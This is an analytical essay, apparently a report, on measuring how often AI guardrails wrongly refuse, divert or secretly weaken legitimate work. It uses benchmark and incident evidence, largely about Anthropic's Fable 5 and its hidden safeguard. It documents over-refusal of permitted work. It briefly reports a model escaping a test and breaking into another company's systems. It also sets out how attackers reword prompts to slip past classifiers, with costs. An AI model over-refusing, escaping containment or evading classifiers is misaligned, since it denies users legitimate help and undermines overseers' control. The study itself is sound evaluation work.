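Language models used as graders need checking too. Weidener and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up test with different system prompts, and one of the three graders labelled 58.1% of the responses it saw as non-responsive, including long technical answers. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% if those labels counted as refusals and 15% if they didn't. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses.

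A second grader from another company is a useful safeguard, though it works better for refusals than for harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two graders to evaluate the 21 models. The over-refusal rates from the two graders had a correlation of 0.99, but the rates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36, mostly because the graders disagreed about responses that mixed help with disclaimers.

Even results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. *Dialectics of Alignment* used phrase matching to detect refusals on 913 hard OR-Bench prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 hand-filtered prompts and a language model that also counted indirect refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* database entry uses phrase matching on 150 harmless prompts, and its 26 models date from 2023 and 2024.

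### Leaked prompts

Public test prompts can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then learn to answer those prompts while still refusing similar ones. Muhamed and colleagues report that models memorise fixed test questions about flawed documents, but there is little direct evidence that this happens with over-refusal tests. In SSP-Bench, models that did well on OR-Bench also tended to do well on newly generated prompts, while XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with scores on the new prompts. Models may have memorised XSTest, which has been public since 2023. XSTest may also measure something different, since many of its questions rely on double meanings and jokes.

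Evaluators can look for memorisation by writing new prompts of the same types and comparing refusal rates on the old and new sets. They can also keep some prompts private. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts but withheld the 15 controls for safety reasons. They posted a digital fingerprint of each control, so a researcher who obtains the text can confirm it is the original.

### Testing the model or the service

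A model's refusal rates can vary widely depending on how people access it. DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless image prompts through OpenAI's API but 51.7% through ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters to the consumer product. ChatGPT also refused more of the harmful prompts, 76.3% compared with 57.2% through the API, but this increase was smaller. J was therefore lower through ChatGPT, at about 0.25 compared with 0.39 through the API. The ChatGPT figures come from a smaller sample.

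The biology results also depend on how the models were accessed. After accounting for task type and risk tier, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than through other routes (95% interval roughly 6 to 78). Graders recorded safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, and in the follow-up most of its refusals came as content-filter messages. The team therefore attributes the higher odds to Anthropic's whole service rather than to the models alone.

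Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the follow-up prompts under three different system prompts, but refused 86.7% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% whatever the instructions, as one would expect if a filter made most of the decisions. Telling the models that the user was a qualified researcher didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused 61.7% of benign prompts, up from 41.7% under the original instructions.

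For someone choosing a service, the right measure is the combined refusal rate of the filters and the model, provided the test accesses the service the same way real users do. A developer trying to reduce refusals needs to know which part of the system refused, because retraining the model won't help with tasks that a filter blocks first. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports the two separately for BioSecBench-Refusal. In one set of results, an API filter blocked 40% of tasks before the model could respond, and the model refused another 20%. With Grok 4.6, by contrast, nearly all refusals came from the model.

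### Uneven refusals across topics and groups

In SSP-Bench, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Other systems over-refuse in different areas. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of harmless image prompts that involved violence and 3% of those about public information. In the biology test, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of ordinary human proteins and 83.6% of requests to design enzymes from the same tier.

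Comparing refusal rates between groups of people needs more care, because prompts about some groups are more often toxic. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group and 20% of those about another are toxic, the model will refuse 41% of the prompts about the first group and 14% of those about the second, even though it treats the groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of toxic and benign prompts. The correction changed rates by up to 2.2 percentage points.

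Comparing only benign prompts avoids most of the problem, and the differences remain. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The study tested only openly available models and English prompts, so the pattern may differ in commercial services and other languages.

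A tendency to refuse also did not protect every group from harmful answers. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused half of ToxiGen's benign prompts but gave harmful responses to 9% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the study.

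## Measuring the loss in live use

A company can't use tests with prepared prompts to measure how often its customers run into a guardrail, because the evaluators choose the prompts. A test made of protein-design requests gives the same result whether one customer in ten designs proteins or one in a million. Live traffic has the right proportions, but the requests are unlabeled, and the company sees only the answer the user got, not the one the user would have got without the guardrail.

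Four methods supply some of the missing information. A company can run a guardrail in the background before letting it act, compare randomly chosen groups of users, have experts review a sample of the blocked requests, or run the same model with two levels of guardrail.

### Running a guardrail unseen

In shadow mode, a new classifier runs on live requests and records which ones it would have stopped, while the service answers them as before. This gives the company a trigger rate for real traffic, by topic, product and customer, before the classifier blocks anything. The company can also see the full answer to every flagged request, which it can't do once the guardrail is live, so reviewers can judge what each user would have missed.

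Shadow mode can't show how people or agents react to being blocked. A blocked user may reword the request, give up or go elsewhere. A blocked agent may retry the same step ten times, so one flag in shadow mode becomes ten in live use. The traffic also reflects the guardrails already in place. If those guardrails drove virologists away last year, shadow mode will understate how often a new classifier would block legitimate virology requests.

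A company can also replay old traffic through a new classifier. For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from users of two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. The method is quick and avoids experimenting on customers, but here a model labeled the sessions as defensive based on Anthropic's policy. In a separate test on searching for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excluded any requests the probes did not flag.

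### Randomised comparison

To find out what people do after a block, a company can randomly assign users to two versions of a guardrail and compare how much they get done. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their mix of legitimate and malicious users. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single sessions, because a user who is blocked in one session may phrase requests differently in the next.

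Such tests need to be large because most sessions never trigger the guardrail. Suppose it acts in 1% of sessions and lowers the task completion rate in those sessions from 80% to 50%. The completion rate across all sessions then falls only from 80% to 79.7%. The company would need about 280,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

Shadow mode lets the test use far fewer sessions. If the classifier runs in both groups but acts in only one, the company can compare just the flagged sessions, following each from its first flag. The test then needs about 36 flagged sessions per group, which would take about 3,600 sessions to collect, or more if a few heavy users account for most of the flags.

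A company could test a bioweapons classifier by randomly varying its threshold within the safety margin, where the company already believes that most requests are harmless. The results would apply only to requests in that margin, but switching the classifier off for half of users would be irresponsible. Companies already have the tools to do this. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran A/B tests, which split users between versions of a product. It used about 20,000 conversations from its chat app and as many from its coding tool to study the model's apparent mood, and the same set-up could compare thresholds.

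Outsiders can't randomise guardrails, but they can sometimes compare results before and after a guardrail changes on a known date. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 and brought it back in July with an added security classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on the company's own tests of professional work. The software engineering score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from a running system's records, where the score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involved connecting software components fell by only 2 points.

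A before-and-after comparison can't by itself rule out that the model also changed. But the score on Mercor's other test, which uses tasks from professional services, barely changed (43.6% to 43.3%), which would be odd if the model had become worse in general. The software blogger paddo (2026) also reports, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, were the same in both releases.

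### Reviewing stopped requests

Neither shadow mode nor a randomised test establishes how many of the stopped requests were legitimate. For that, experts have to read them. Suppose a company draws 400 stopped requests at random and its experts judge 372 of them legitimate. The estimated share of wrong stops is *p* = 372/400 = 93%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/400) = 0.025,

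or 2.5 percentage points. If the service stopped 50,000 of its 10 million requests that day, between about 45,000 and 48,000 of the stops were wrong, which is a little under 0.5% of traffic.

The margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for experts who disagree or are unsure, which can easily shift the estimate by more than 2.5 points. It also assumes that the 400 requests are independent. If one malfunctioning agent sent 60 of them, the sample contains far less information than 400 independent requests would, so it's wise to sample at most one request per account or to report the share of affected accounts separately.

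Breaking the sample down by topic quickly widens the margins of error. If 40 of the 400 requests concern biology and 37 of those are legitimate, the true legitimate share for biology could be from about 80% to 97%. A company that cares about biologists should draw a separate sample of blocked biology requests.

A review of stopped requests also does not cover harmful requests that got through. Sampling the answered requests in the same way rarely helps, because when only one in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none. Because harmful requests are so rare, even a good filter can have a figure like 93% for the share of its stops that were legitimate requests.

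Measuring the loss also requires letting someone read the requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and logs each time a person accesses it. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

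### Sessions, requests and steps

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some of its safeguards lifted. But a session can be a single question or a day's work by an agent. Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that a per-session rate is reassuring for chat but much less so for long automated jobs, which Anthropic promotes the model for.

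If a guardrail has a chance *p* of interrupting any one step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it interrupts a job of *n* steps at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, a ten-step conversation has a 1% chance of an interruption and a 500-step job has a 39% chance. Conversely, if 5% of ten-step sessions trigger the guardrail, the rate per step is about 0.5%, and 92% of 500-step jobs would trigger it.

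Real steps aren't independent, because one job tends to stay on one subject. Suppose that a tenth of jobs involve biology and that the guardrail interrupts 1% of the steps in those jobs and none in the others. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of 500-step jobs are interrupted, including nearly every biology job, rather than the 39% expected if steps were independent. A company can't work out the overall share of interrupted jobs or the share among biology jobs from the average rate, so it has to count interrupted jobs directly.

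The loss also depends on what the service does after an interruption. If it keeps the conversation on the weaker model after a flag, an early flag affects every later step. With independent steps and *p* at 0.1%, the weaker model would do about 21% of the steps across a set of 500-step jobs. Its share would be 0.1% if only the flagged steps went to the weaker model.

If there is no fallback, the user may lose work already done. LatchBio, which builds software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused harmless biology tasks late in the analysis. In 40% of those late refusals, the model had opened a file in a format commonly used for single-cell data.

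Logs can also undercount refusals. Heloir Yan explains that when Fable 5 refuses a request on the API, the service returns an ordinary success code and records the refusal in a separate field. Monitoring software that checks for errors will miss it, and an agent may continue as if the step had worked. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, logged switches to the weaker model as separate events, so testers had to search for those events.

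### One model under two levels of guardrail

Comparing results with and without a guardrail is easiest when a developer releases one model under two levels of guardrail, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Version 5.2 keeps this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets Fable, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

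The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores below come from Anthropic, and the other scores come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's figures. All are percentages.

| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 5 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 5 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 0.5 |
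| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 5 | 42 | 45 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 5.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 5.1 |

The guardrails barely lower scores on most of these tests. The exception is Terminal-Bench, whose fourth version has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and making graphics processors run faster. The gap there is 5.1 points, or between three and four tasks. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the security safeguards in a footnote to its results, although the tasks aren't about security. If so, the safeguards are hindering legitimate work.

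The size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the difference has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. A task-by-task comparison would show whether the loss came from a few tasks that the classifier nearly always diverted. The figures also do not establish that the loss grew between version 5 and version 5.1. It may well have grown even if the classifier triggered no more often, because a user who falls back to the same older model loses more as the new one improves.

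What the higher score represents is also unclear, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. The 5.1 points could therefore be the loss under ordinary access compared with trusted access, or compared with no outer guardrails. Either way, the comparison leaves out the effect of refusals trained into the model, because both versions share them.

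Anthropic doesn't publish a separate score for Fable 5.1 on security work itself. Its classifiers fired on all the security tests and Opus 4.8 took over, so the results were nearly identical to that model's. Those tests mostly involve building exploits, which Anthropic intends to block.

A guardrail against misuse can make a service slightly less safe in other respects, and task scores may not show this. Anthropic repeated its automated audit of the model's behaviour with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on, using about 720 simulated investigations per model. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on several measures because the older models that took over were somewhat more prone to bad behaviour.

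### Outside tests of Fable 5

Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so when Fable 5 refused a request, they had to either count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a high rate of refusals on biology and security questions, which led the company to use Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI calculated scores both ways, and did the same in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), where Opus 5 also served as a fallback. The main results are below, with the June figures taken from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

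| Test | Version | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

In June, the choice of scoring changed Fable 5's overall score by 0.22 points and its rank on GPQA Diamond from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have received at least 38% of the science questions, since it answered that share of them correctly. The overall score barely changed because the index consists mostly of business tasks, so it could be a reasonable guide for a bank but not for a chemistry department.

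The right-hand column applies to developers who call the model through the API without setting up a fallback. The left-hand column applies to people whose requests pass automatically to Opus 4.8, and who probably lost very little on GPQA Diamond. Neither column shows how Fable 5 would have scored without the guardrail, so the gap between them doesn't measure the loss the guardrail caused.

The September results also show that the classifiers affected tasks far from weapons or hacking. Scoring fallbacks as failures lowered scores on two legal tests by nearly a point each. On SRE Bench (the initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running), 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback.

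Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only a blended score. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and Fable 5 still came first with 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, the highest result recorded at the time. These results are good evidence that the service as a whole was strong, but blended scores don't measure how much stronger it would have been without the classifiers.

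The figures for Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. This is a test of long professional tasks, which Snorkel AI, one of its funders, says researchers at the University of California, Berkeley co-lead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it finished alone, while tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. These numbers don't fit together. With 35% of tasks diverted, the composite would be

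0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%.

A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, and rounding can't explain the gap between that and 35%. The 35% may be based on a different way of counting refusals or a different set of tasks. The separate pass rates are still informative, but the 35% isn't a reliable basis for calculating a total loss.

### Why diverted tasks differ from the rest

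The gap in pass rates between diverted tasks and the others is an unreliable measure of the loss from fallbacks, because a classifier doesn't divert tasks at random. On SRE Bench, the published scores imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone, or 42%, and that 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback passed, or 16%. If Fable 5.1 would otherwise have passed 42% of the diverted tasks too, the fallbacks caused about 50 additional failures. But the classifier may tend to divert intricate tasks, with long logs and references to attacks. If Fable 5.1 would have failed those tasks anyway, the loss could be close to zero.

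Testers can check whether the diverted tasks are harder than the others by comparing how a model without the same guardrails scores on both groups. In Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's unaided result and 24.0% in the comparison with the composite. Those figures seem to cover the tasks Fable 5 finished alone and the full set, respectively. If so, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, and Fable 5's drop from 22.8% to 17.6% looks like a real loss from the switch.

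Even so, 17.6% doesn't measure Opus 4.8 alone, because the switch came partway through. Opus 4.8 by itself scored 15.8% on what appear to be the tasks that Fable finished unaided. Fable may have done useful work on the diverted tasks before the switch, or those tasks may have suited Opus better.

Leaving out refused tasks introduces a similar bias. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both models completed, and Fable led by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus completed. Scoring those refusals as zero would lower Fable's average to 90.3, and Opus would lead if it averaged more than about 32 on the same tasks. Without the disclosure, readers would have seen Fable's narrow lead but not the loss to users from its refusals.

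Task selection also explains some apparent contradictions between testers. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 at launch on 200 security-related coding tasks, drawn from software with known fixes, and recorded no refusals, whereas Vals AI reported nearly 100% refusals on its security questions. Both results can be right because "security" covers everything from repairing a bug to exploiting one. LatchBio found similar variation within biology, where Fable 5.1 refused less often when the work involved common laboratory species or building data pipelines.

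### Security defenders

Benchmarks can't show how much a refusal harms someone who is under attack. The competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues collected come closer, because students wrote them while under attack. Models refused 12.2% of the prompts on average, but the rate varied widely by task. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (tighten its settings against attack), 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident, and none of the requests to analyse logs.

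Wording seems to explain part of this. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The two groups weren't matched pairs, so the prompts with those words may also have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues call the groups semantically equivalent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Later services rely much more on separate classifiers than these 2024 models did, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

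The team's method of counting refusals adds further uncertainty. They used a program that searched for stock phrases, and checked it against human labels on 200 responses. The program marked 50% of these as refusals and the human annotators marked 35%, so the researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the program marked only 12.2% of the full collection as refusals, so the 200 responses are very unlikely to be typical of it.

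If the sample contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, the reported agreement of 80% implies that 35 of the flagged responses weren't refusals and 5 of the unflagged ones were. Unflagged responses are much more common in the full collection, so the two errors would roughly cancel and the corrected rate would still be about 12%.

The study doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the defenders. The researchers describe a plan to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. A correlation would be hard to interpret because stronger teams may ask for more advanced help and so be refused more often.

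*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a case from a real incident. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused the forensic request. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how long.

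Bianco works for Talos, the threat-research group of Cisco, which sells security products and incident-response services. Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject, and his conclusion that defenders need models they control themselves should be read with that in mind. One incident can't show how often such refusals happen, but this one shows that they can take up time during an emergency, even for an organisation that had an alternative model available and the expertise to run it.

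His advice that security teams monitor their own refusal rates is sound whichever product they buy. A refusal rate leaves out the task, whether an incident was under way, what the analyst did next and how many minutes it took, so a useful log would record these too.

### Complaints and app ratings

Complaints are a poor measure of how much users lose, though they are easy to collect. People can complain only about what they notice, and they often misjudge the cause. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users insisted that the model had become dumber, but according to paddo, a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

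The number of complaints also depends on how visible the guardrail is. One guardrail might openly refuse 1,000 legitimate requests while another quietly weakens 5,000 answers. If 5% of the refused users complain and 0.2% of those given weaker answers do, the company would receive 50 complaints about the first guardrail and 10 about the second, which affected five times as many requests. Judged by complaints, replacing open refusals with weaker answers would look like an improvement. Some complaints will also come from people whose requests the guardrail was right to stop.

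App ratings are even less sensitive, because they also reflect price, speed and outages. Suppose an app has 100,000 raters who give it 4.5 stars on average, and 1,000 of them are biologists who switch to one star when a new guardrail blocks their work. The average falls to 4.47, which an app store will still display as 4.5. If the biologists cancel their accounts without changing their ratings, the average stays at 4.5.

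Complaints are still a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and evaluators can turn them into new test prompts. To measure how users feel, a company can ask one short question to a random sample of users it has just blocked, and ask the same question to similar users it hasn't blocked.

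## Finding changes the user was not told about

A guardrail that weakens answers without the user's knowledge draws few complaints and produces no refusals to count. Anthropic built such a guardrail into Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew it within two days.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In its launch post, the company said it would send requests on three subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). It promised to tell users whenever it did this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out the next day that the post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and risks.

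The fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic's examples were building the systems for a model's first stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but the service would make it worse at them, and the user would not know. The card named three possible methods:

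- **Prompt modification** changes or adds to the user's text before the model reads it, as some image generators do.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal activity while it works, which push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

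Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that is 3,000 requests. The share could be much higher within the affected organisations. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would alter about 30% of them. If they were ten times busier than average, it would alter about 3%.

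The card gave no estimate of how much worse the altered answers would be, or how many would go to people with legitimate requests. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the revised system card. Anthropic tracked these failures because they seemed to distress the model. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched, but that finding doesn't measure how good the answers were.

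Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, though the least scrupulous rivals would ignore this. A spokesperson later added national security as a reason, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

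Researchers objected within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Anthropic apologised late on Wednesday and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card to match on 11 June.

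The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, which some critics minded most. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post in which Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

Some of the coverage contains errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but that is how the visible replacement works. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) puts the share affected at roughly 0.05% of tasks, but the figure should be 0.03% of traffic. That is the figure in the original passage, which Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* before Anthropic replaced it, and Goldman reports the same number.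 Noqta may have confused it with the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but that is a guess.

### Does secrecy make a guardrail narrower?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its original choice to make the safeguard invisible. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which the company said let it ship quickly with "very few false positives".

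The reasoning is plausible, because a notice lets an attacker see after every attempt whether the wording got through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites an attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided by the classifier's flags, until the classifier misses it. A developer who expects such attacks has to block a wider band of similar requests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this point even though he thinks hiding the safeguard was a bad mistake.

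Hiding a safeguard might make it much more expensive to evade. An attacker facing a visible safeguard can tell from one attempt whether a wording gets past it. If a hidden safeguard instead lowered the model's success rate on a task from 50% to 45%, the attacker would need about 1,600 runs of each wording to detect the drop reliably. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens (word fragments), so a run that produced 20,000 tokens would cost about $1. Testing 1,000 wordings this way would cost about $1.6 million.

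But a safeguard that lowers a rival's success rate by only five percentage points hardly slows the rival down. If it lowered the rate from 80% to 50%, about 36 runs per wording would be enough to detect it, and the same search would cost $36,000. So the more a hidden safeguard slows a rival, the easier it is to find, at least for a well-funded laboratory of the kind Anthropic most wanted to stop. The attacker still needs something to compare against, and one commenter on the essay doubted that someone who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research would recognise a weakened version.

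Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't also use silence against hacking, which seems more dangerous, if silence works better. Anthropic's stated reason for silence was speed, which mattered for hacking too. The company could also have launched quickly with a broad, visible classifier for AI development, as it did for biology, though this would have caused more false positives.

It is unclear whether false positives rose after the reversal, as a spokesperson warned Goldman they might. One commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter would not have known without the notice, because the work was high quality. This fits Anthropic's prediction, but nobody outside the company can say how often the hidden version made the same mistake. Anthropic could answer the question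 by publishing how many requests each version flagged and how many of those its reviewers judged legitimate.

### What hidden errors cost

Critics argued that users can't report an error they can't see. Visible errors seem to get fixed. On 10 June, Fable 5's filters downgraded the question "What is protein?", but the model answered it normally by the time Understanding AI published its article. This doesn't prove that complaints led to the fix. Anthropic could also have looked for hidden errors in its own records, since it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But its reviewers would have had no help from the users, who knew what the requests were for, and no outside pressure to hurry.

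A second worry was that the safeguard could expand to alter more traffic. Nothing suggests that it did in its two days of use, but outsiders could not have checked. If the share of altered traffic had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, users might have noticed some decline in quality, but they could not have told whether the safeguard had expanded or the model had become worse.

The third objection concerns people whom the safeguard never touched. Suppose that 20% of ordinary answers to machine-learning questions are bad, and 60% of altered ones. If the safeguard alters 0.03% of a user's requests and the user gets a bad answer, the chance that the answer was altered is

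0.0003 × 0.6 / (0.0003 × 0.6 + 0.9997 × 0.2) = 0.09%.

At an organisation where the safeguard alters 30% of requests, the same calculation gives 56%. Users don't know which situation they are in, so they can't rule out the safeguard as the cause, even though most would be wrong to blame it.

The resulting caution can do more harm than the altered answers. Mowshowitz imagines that people worry about 3% of queries when the safeguard affects only 0.03%. On the service with 10 million daily requests, users would worry about 300,000 answers a day. If they spend two minutes double-checking each one, they lose 10,000 hours a day. The 3,000 altered answers would each have to waste more than three hours of a user's time to do as much harm.

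There is a little evidence that such caution set in. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. They were close to the controversy and reacting on its first day, so they may not be typical. Still, anyone who avoided the model lost all of its extra value, even though the safeguard had not altered any of their answers.

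Mowshowitz also argues, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company trains its models to hold back in some ways that users don't see. But such training usually affects everyone who asks the same thing, so a public test can reveal it. The Fable 5 safeguard acted only on requests that a detector flagged, so a model could score well on public tests and still do worse for a particular researcher.

I find the third objection the hardest to answer, because a more accurate detector would not remove the doubt.

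A delayed notice might have been a better compromise. If Anthropic had notified each affected account once a month, attackers would have learned little about any single wording, and legitimate users could still have complained.

### What logs can reveal

The easiest way to look for an undisclosed change is to read what the service returns along with the answer. Fable 5's visible refusals and fallbacks leave traces in API responses and session logs. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's apps also name the model that answered, and API responses include a category for each refusal and a record of any automatic fallback the developer has opted in to.

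A user who wants to measure fallbacks should therefore save the time of each request, the model requested, the model returned, the reason for stopping and any fallback events. The time matters because Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any point, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* observes.

Records of this kind helped expose two episodes at OpenAI. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o found that other models were answering some of their messages, and some found the evidence in data that the service sent to their browsers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. ChatGPT did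 not tell users about a switch unless they asked.

The second episode involved Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it would send requests with a raised cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. Codex at first showed no notice when this happened. Developers discovered the switch by comparing the model they had requested with the one named in the server's response. OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged some requests by mistake and later added a notice.

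Logs would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The same model answered, so the model name in the response would have been correct, and there was no refusal or fallback to record. Testers can find a change like that only by examining the answers.

### Repeating matched tasks

The most direct test is to give the model two versions of a task that differ only in the suspected trigger. A tester might take a program that splits a large calculation across many machines, plant a bug in it, and ask the model to fix the bug. The comments and variable names would describe training a language model in one version and a weather simulation in the other. The code does the same thing in both, so the same automatic check can grade the repairs.

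The tester should start a new session for each run and alternate the versions in random order, so that a busy afternoon or a software update affects both equally. The tester should also use separate, randomly assigned accounts for the two versions, since flags can accumulate on an account.

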